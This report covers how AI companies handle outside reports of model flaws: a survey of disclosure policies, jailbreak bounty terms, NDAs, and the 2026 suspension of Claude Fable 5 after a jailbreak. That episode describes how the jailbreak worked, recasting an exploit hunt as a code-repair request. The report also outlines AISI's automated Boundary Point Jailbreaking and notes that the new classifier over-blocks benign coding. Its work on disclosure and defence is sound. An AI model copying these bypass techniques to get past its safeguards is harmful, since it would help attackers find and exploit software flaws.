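Developers can update a classifier against a new jailbreak only once they know about it, and outsiders find many jailbreaks. Companies usually invite outsiders' reports through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which pays nothing, or a bug bounty, which pays for reports that qualify. The written terms of these programmes set out which flaws the company will consider. Many AI companies publish no such terms, and most companies that publish them don't mention AI flaws in them.

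### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how AI companies handle reports of flaws. The University of Edinburgh researchers chose companies from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, because many firms that advertise AI use little of it. For each of the 264 companies, they looked for a reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies or contact notices. Where a company's policy mentioned AI, they also traced changes to it up to August 2025. Two researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 statements about AI by topic, with an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

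Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no public channel for security reports, not even an email address. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. At the other extreme, 68% of companies that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms had no channel, possibly because attackers find those products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

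The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Planting harmful training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
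| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies were clearly much more willing to accept reports of flaws that broke an ordinary security rule, such as the rule that one customer cannot read another's data, than reports about what a model had written.

The lack of a patch does not explain this difference, because most of the policies that mentioned adversarial examples or prompt injection accepted them, and nobody can patch those either. When companies explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, five said the results were not reproducible, and four accepted the risk because they considered it low. Only two said they could not patch the flaw.

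Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups and called 46 of them proactive. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and gave testers guidance. Another 29 only added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, excluded AI reports from their bounties but offered a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI has since opened a paid programme for some AI reports.

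The largest group, 115 companies, had policies that did not mention AI. Such companies may still act on a report, as Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, did when it fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. In 49 cases, the company used an outside platform, such as HackerOne, whose reporting form had categories for AI flaws. A finder could file a report there without knowing whether the company would accept it.

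The researchers called the last 103 companies restrictive, but only seven had explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel at all, and some may be young firms that have not yet set one up.

The earliest AI-related change in the study came in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Piao and colleagues report that the software company Asana was the first to accept prompt injection, in 2020. That date may be wrong, because the term only came into use in 2022. Most changes are more recent, and 70% of the policies' mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024.

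### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude jailbreaks from their security bounties but pay for a narrow class of them under separate programs. A 2025 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules says that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechTarget quoted the same explanation when the bounty opened in 2023. OpenAI asks researchers to report such problems through a feedback form and does not pay for reports made there.

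In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not count as security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the maximum payment for this bounty, and DIGIT lists the maximum for the security bounty. In July OpenAI (2026) made permanent a third programme, which covers biological weapons safeguards.

| | Security bounty | Safety bounty | Bio bounty |
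|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Only with a direct effect on security | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Universal jailbreaks on biology |
| Prompt injection | Only with a direct effect on security | Accepted if it harms a user and works at least half the time | Not covered |
| Maximum payment | $100,000 | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| Who can take part | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who follows the rules | Approved applicants |

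The safety bounty shows that OpenAI will pay for a structural flaw if there is a clear victim, such as a user whose agent leaks private information. OpenAI may make an exception for flaws outside its listed categories if the finder shows a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That condition favours flaws with a simple repair, because the finder of a structural flaw could at best suggest a mitigation.

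OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time also excludes attacks that could harm many people. A report of an injection that works one time in five would not qualify, even though a criminal who got it in front of 1,000 people's assistants would succeed about 200 times. The threshold does save OpenAI's staff from investigating results they cannot repeat.

OpenAI's bio bounty has become easier to join and pays more. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) accepted applications for three weeks and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. The permanent programme accepts applications at any time.

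Anthropic divides reports similarly. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty but asks people to email it about them. It pays for jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which also requires an application. Anthropic launched its bounty for universal jailbreaks in 2024, and in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it invited attacks on classifiers it had not yet released. Since 2026 it has also run a more open, unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

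### The terms at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Piao and colleagues quote the policies that Google, Microsoft and Meta had in 2025. Google accepted reports of attacks that copy a model, because a model's design and weights can be valuable intellectual property. It had a separate reward programme for abuse of its products, but it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and might be impossible to mitigate completely.

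Microsoft changed its AI terms more often than any other company in the study, mainly to revise how it judged reports and what it paid for them. It published a separate severity table for AI flaws and described each type. For example, it called an input that reliably produces a highly unexpected output an adversarial perturbation. Meta rejected results that finders could not reproduce consistently and paid less when an attack gave only limited internal access.

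AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model content from their disclosure programmes. Under xAI's bounty terms, reports about its models go to an email address.

### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty programme

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

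A bounty works best when a finder describes one error, an engineer corrects it and the company pays the first person who reported it. But a jailbreak report often describes another way to exploit a weakness the company already knows about. Reducing that weakness may require new training data, different training methods, better classifiers and a clearer policy on what the model should refuse. Machine-learning researchers, policy staff and specialists in subjects such as biology all have to contribute, and they may not finish within a 90-day deadline.

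Paying for every jailbreak could also become expensive without removing the cause. In one study, which shares an author with the AI Frontiers article, researchers combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. At $50,000 each, 100 such reports would cost $5 million, which a company might better spend on research.

In their article, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research training programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, dispute Google's reason, arguing that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot find out what happened to the report. A separate form covers content that is illegal in the user's country. Neither tool lets a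 user explain the method behind a jailbreak, which a developer would need to block the whole class.

Google and its critics seem to mean different things by "fix". A developer may be able to mitigate a class of jailbreaks within days by blocking them, while removing the cause could take years. A report can help with the mitigation even when it adds nothing to the long-term research. A company can also limit its spending by paying only for the first jailbreak that passes a demanding test, as OpenAI did with its five questions.

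Google's point about the user's own session is convincing if a bounty is meant to protect other customers. It is much weaker when a model helps a user with weapons, because the potential victims may never have used the product.

Barton-Cooper also says that he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. He says he attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. His account covers a single report and does not establish whether anyone at xAI read the email or acted on it.

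Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit it. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but companies could also fail to acknowledge reports because their safety teams are overworked.

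Gleave and Barton-Cooper also criticise how companies grade the jailbreaks they do accept. Each developer uses its own criteria, often unpublished, and has a reason to play down a successful attack on its product. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers, and he reports that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert. FAR.AI could gain work from more outside testing, but a published standard would also make its own claims easier to check.

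### Confidentiality agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their paid jailbreak programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. Participants need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

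Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these restrictions as indefinite, unlike an ordinary embargo, which ends. For its security bounty, OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. OpenAI (2025) also asks people who report security flaws to keep the details private until it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", and then works with them on a publication date. If a flaw has no solution, the date depends on what mitigation OpenAI considers sufficient.

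There are good reasons to keep a jailbreak secret for longer than a software bug. If a working prompt is published, someone could use it to get help with a weapon before the developer blocks it. Even a blocked prompt may help an attacker who rewords it. By contrast, publishing details of the Heartbleed bug did little to endanger people who had installed the patch.

But secrecy also keeps warnings from others who need them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the NDAs do not clearly allow a finder to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. The NDAs also prevent finders from telling governments. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

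Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would protect the most dangerous details, though a general description may be enough for an attacker if the technique is very simple, as with many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in 2024.

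### Legal protection for testers

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. Jailbreak researchers may need this protection because developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to produce harmful answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry that a safe harbour may not cover jailbreak research if the company excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

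OpenAI largely addressed this concern for its own models in the 2025 rules for its security bounty. It extended its safe harbour to research on model problems, although it would not pay for them, and the rules overrode any conflicting agreement. Researchers had to use their own accounts, report their findings promptly, avoid threats, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised publication. A researcher who published because OpenAI had not acted might therefore lose the protection.

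Anthropic's terms are less clear. Anthropic generally presumes that people who follow the rules of its security bounty are acting in good faith, but it makes the final decision itself. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* invites reports of jailbreaks but excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, so researchers might be unsure how to find a jailbreak without doing either. HackerOne's listing for Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, showed a general safe harbour, but the entry for a separate AI safe harbour was blank.

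### What the NCSC and AISI proposed

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed how to run programmes of this kind in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. They use "safeguard bypass" to mean any method of getting past a model's protections, including a jailbreak. The agencies started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which helps organisations set up a process for ordinary security reports. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

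Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main principles:

- The developer defines the scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success. OpenAI's five-question test does this, whereas a button for unsafe answers does not.
- The developer reviews its own safeguards and deals with the weaknesses it finds before opening the programme. Otherwise it may pay outsiders to report problems its staff could have found.
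- Staff can easily track and reproduce each report. The agencies suggest unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. An exact record is especially useful because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

The agencies broadly welcomed the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic but warned that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, so developers need mature security management first, or they may mishandle reported bypasses. If Barton-Cooper's account is accurate, xAI had an address for reports but no reliable way of replying to them.

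The agencies left difficult questions open, including how to reward finders, how public a programme should be and how to mitigate the weaknesses it uncovers. They also asked how to judge severity without knowing where someone will use the model. The same bypass might be trivial in a homework helper but serious in an agent that can transfer money. Another question was how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give that job to an independent central body.

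### How a closed report can leave the flaw in place

A company can close a report of a structural flaw without changing anything, sometimes because the flaw is already known. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in its code or configuration. That is reasonable for an ordinary bug, because duplicate reports stop mattering once the company releases a patch. But people can keep finding new ways to exploit a structural flaw for years after it becomes known. Microsoft treated EchoLeak and SearchLeak as separate vulnerabilities, though a stricter company could have dismissed the second as another case of prompt injection.

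Other companies close reports because they consider the behaviour intended. Piao and colleagues report that the travel company Skyscanner described some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This reasoning is sometimes correct, as when OpenAI rejects reports that ChatGPT can run Python code inside a sealed environment. Running code is a feature, and the code should not be able to affect anything outside. The reasoning is less satisfactory when customers still have to protect themselves, as they did after Google called the permissions in Vertex AI intended and Anthropic called the behaviour of MCP expected.

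A report may also be outside a programme's scope, whether or not the flaw is dangerous. The bank Nubank "temporarily" excluded reports about applications built on language models, so the same report could become eligible later without any change to the product.

A decision not to fix a reported flaw may leave little public record. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers and generally does not assign numbers to flaws on its own servers. If the finder has also signed an NDA, customers may have no way to learn that the company received a report and left the flaw in place.

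These programmes may exclude many problems. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with some 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of problems that attract attention. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track reports of harmful content and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all these problems.

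## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, June and July 2026

A developer usually decides how serious a reported jailbreak is and what to do about it. In June 2026, however, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, three days after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic took it offline for everyone for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

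Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using the same hacking abilities.

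Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AISI, outside firms and the company's own staff attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

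AISI, however, had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer work in which the model acts as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's own documentation for these findings.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw it had found. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

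The method seems to have been simple. Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers reworded a red-teaming exercise as a repair job. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the technique relied on an ability of the model that programmers use every day.

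Accounts differ on who reported what. CNAS mentions researchers at Amazon "and several other companies". An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. The official may have meant Fable 5, since the two share an underlying model. A jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny also publicly claimed to have broken the model's safeguards, but the published accounts trace the government's order to Amazon's report, not to Pliny's claim.

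On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign national, including its own employees, wherever that person lived. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

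### The case for withdrawing the model

The government gave few technical reasons in public. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributes the controls to Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5, saying it had damaged the government's trust. CNAS likewise writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic may have had very little time to do either. The person close to the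 company told Reuters that the administration had contacted Anthropic on 12 June, the day of the letter.

There is a reasonable argument for withdrawing a model in this position. If safeguards are the main barrier between the public and an exceptional hacking tool, one successful bypass shows that the barrier has a gap, and nobody can tell in the first few days how large it is. A company can restore a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can undo a break-in at a bank or a power company. On this view, a short suspension is justified because it allows time to investigate.

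Export controls were an odd way to achieve this. As written, the order barred researchers in allied countries from using Fable 5 but left American criminals free to use it. It blocked everyone only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Export-control experts told Reuters that the department may have lacked the authority for the order, because companies generally provide AI models through remote access, which the regulations do not cover. One expert said the department had never before used this power under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act.

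The government was already in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The dispute made the order harder to accept as a purely technical judgement, though it does not show that the security concern was false.

### Anthropic's objection

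Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such weakness, and said that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments."

CNAS, which wanted the government to have a stronger role, agrees with the first step. Safeguards learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests from examples, and no amount of data makes that boundary exact. Attackers have also become better at finding the gaps. When a model refuses every harmful request, an attacker can't tell which attempt came closest. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique from February 2026, gets around this by distorting the requests until some of them pass.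 The program uses the share that passes as a score and tries to keep it high while gradually removing the distortion.

Anthropic is right that the government's standard would have halted all releases if any narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, because testers find such jailbreaks in every model. But the officials' complaints suggest a more limited rule, under which the government acts only when a model has unusual hacking abilities and its developer does not respond quickly. That rule would allow most releases. Techzine suggests that the episode led OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages, which would be a delay rather than a halt.

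Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts. CNAS also lists cutting off public access as a measure a government might take, but wants officials to assess the severity of a jailbreak first.

Anthropic also argued that this particular jailbreak did no harm. On 12 June it said the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same ones. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

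Anthropic made these comparisons itself. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor "at most" but admitted knowing very little about the specifics, and CNAS described the severity as contested. The 12 June statement also did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged only on 30 June. More importantly, the comparisons show that the answers Amazon's researchers reported were unremarkable, but they do not show what the same technique might have obtained from Fable 5 with more difficult code.

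Independent evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model was hard to jailbreak broadly. FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that developing one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. An attack on the weakest of the four, Grok 4.5, cost $58. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, so its results provide little evidence about narrow ones like Amazon's.

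### The return and the new classifier

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

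The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the agency thought well even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

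Anthropic's repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The model can still find the flaws, but the company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop a reworded version of the technique.

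When the classifier blocks a request, the software notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked user may get much the same answer from this weaker model unless its own safeguards block the request. That is consistent with Anthropic's view that the answers were harmless. If they were, the main benefit of the repair would be to stop people from using the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

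#### The safety margin

Anthropic already blocked many requests that it considered probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin. In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
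| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The margin is a buffer that covers much of the third category and part of the fourth. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier lets through only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. An attacker needs a stronger technique to reach the first two categories. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and believes Amazon's technique reached only the margin.

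That description fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The bypass produced a kind of output that the classifiers should have stopped, although Anthropic could reply that code even its smallest model can write is not very dangerous.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no rate. Amazon's researchers had made their jailbreak look like a normal request to repair code, so a classifier that catches it will also catch some normal repair requests. Many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad even before the suspension.

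### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in the model and set up a team to watch its main reporting channels at all hours. The programme's terms are much looser than those of the company's paid one. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

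Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ because of outside pressure, since the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. Another possible explanation is that answers about biological weapons are more dangerous to circulate than answers about software flaws, because defenders can then repair the flaws. The looser terms cover only one model and one kind of harm.

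Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to notify them of significant jailbreaks, and to take part in a planned federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

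An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level help that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth: how many different tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
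| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the initial level, with one exception. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0:

```
capability gain = 0:  initial level = CJS-0
otherwise:            initial level = band containing (gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)
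always:               final level ≥ initial level
```

The last line means an assessor can raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may be more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings. Or there may be no near-term mitigation, because the jailbreak "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

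#### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging library that a great many programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Suppose that a jailbroken model finds it:

| | December 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can other tools find the flaw? | No, by assumption | Yes, every scanner detects it |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
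| Next step | Score the other three axes and add them up | Stop |
| Level | Set by the total, and an assessor could raise it because the flaw is new and critical | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing at both dates, but in 2026 its answer gives an attacker nothing new. The 2026 result would therefore be CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique was to find or use.

### Does the scale measure the right things?

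A scale like this makes it easier to see where the parties disagree. Under the CJS draft, Anthropic could argue that Amazon's technique had a capability gain of zero because other models gave the same answers, and officials would have to say which answers those models could not give. But the scale is also convenient for Anthropic, which drafted it after the dispute, because it would probably put the disputed jailbreak at the lowest level.

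The score therefore depends heavily on who assigns it. Anthropic reviews the reports about its own model, and the capability gain depends on which other models it chooses for comparison and how hard it tries to get results from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft and called on other developers to join and to cover other dangers. CNAS would give the assessment to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce the attack, try variants of it and run it against models across the industry. Government assessors would have less commercial interest in a low score, though the government was a party to the dispute in June.

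CNAS also proposed four axes, which mostly overlap with Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. This axis would have been useful for Fable 5, since AISI took only days to get from a jailbreak that worked for a single exchange to one that worked for extended agent work.

The moving baseline is sound for deciding what to fix first, because developers would waste effort and annoy many programmers if they urgently blocked help that any free scanner provides. It is a weaker measure of total danger. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly protected rival model for $58, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little, and its score falls. Each company's failure then looks minor because of the others' failures, while the amount of harmful help available keeps growing. Scores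 also go out of date as the baseline moves, so a CJS level means little without the date of the assessment.

A narrow but permanent flaw tends to rank low. Suppose a jailbreak gives experts some real help with a single vulnerability, and Anthropic cannot block it without also blocking ordinary debugging. It scores zero for breadth, and zero for discoverability if the finder keeps it secret, so only the other two axes add to its total. An assessor may raise the level because no mitigation is available, but the draft does not require this or set the size of the increase. A broad public jailbreak that Anthropic can block quickly would start much higher.

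That order makes sense for an emergency team, since the broad jailbreak can do more damage today. Customers deciding whether to rely on a model might prefer the opposite order, because they will be exposed to the permanent flaw for as long as they use the model.

The provision's wording is also ambiguous, because it refers both to having no near-term *mitigation* and to taking a long time to *patch*. Amazon's technique exploited the model's ability to find bugs, which nobody can patch without making it a worse programmer, but Anthropic had a mitigation within about two weeks. If the test is mitigation, the provision would not apply to that jailbreak. If the test is patching, it would apply to that jailbreak and to most others, since few have a patch at all.

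### The industry version of November 2026

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to the Forum's but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. The Forum's framework also covers only cybersecurity, as Kumari explains in *Explained*.

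The framework keeps the four axes under slightly different names and scores each from zero to three. Two axes measure severity and two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The top score for scope requires the technique to work without a redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

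The baseline still moves as other models and tools improve. But the Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. This partly addresses the worry that a narrow flaw at the bottom of the scale would be ignored, although each company decides what to do about it.

The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

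## Shared reporting and legal duties, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and the US government argued over a jailbreak in one company's model, but a structural flaw often affects models from several companies. The person who finds it usually reports it to only one of them, so the others keep running systems with the same weakness and their customers get no warning. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have tried to set up ways to share such reports, and some new laws require companies to report certain failures to a government.

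### A wider definition and an independent panel

The CVE catalogue defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may damage none of these. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The term covers bias and harmful output as well as security problems.

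Under this proposal, each developer would state the intent and scope in an extended model card, a public document that describes a model or a whole system. The intent covers what the system is for and how well it should perform. For example, a maker of malware detectors might promise a false alarm rate of 0.001. The scope is mainly a list of known problems that the developer cannot or will not resolve in the next year.

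A report would then go through four steps:

1. The finder submits examples of inputs, along with outputs that the model should not have produced.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the report.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour violates the model card.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel would be most useful when the evidence is statistical. An easy method for getting spam past a filter is worth reporting, but a single missed message is an ordinary error, and many cases fall somewhere between. A developer may reply that the finder chose unrepresentative examples, and only the developer may have the data to prove it. The panel could examine that data confidentially and decide who was right.

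The scope list creates a problem for structural flaws, because Cattell and colleagues would let a developer list a flaw it cannot fix as out of scope and then reject every report of it. One of their sample entries excludes prompt injection for a language model with no protections. Customers would at least see the exclusion before they relied on the model, which they cannot do when a company closes a report in private. Cattell and colleagues also wanted developers to extend their cards when many people adopt a use the card does not mention, so that a developer could not avoid reports about a popular use by leaving it out.

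This kind of appeal settles a dispute between one finder and one developer, but it does not warn other developers whose models have the same flaw.

### Reports that go to everyone affected

A group of 34 researchers took up that problem the following year in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarised its three proposals:

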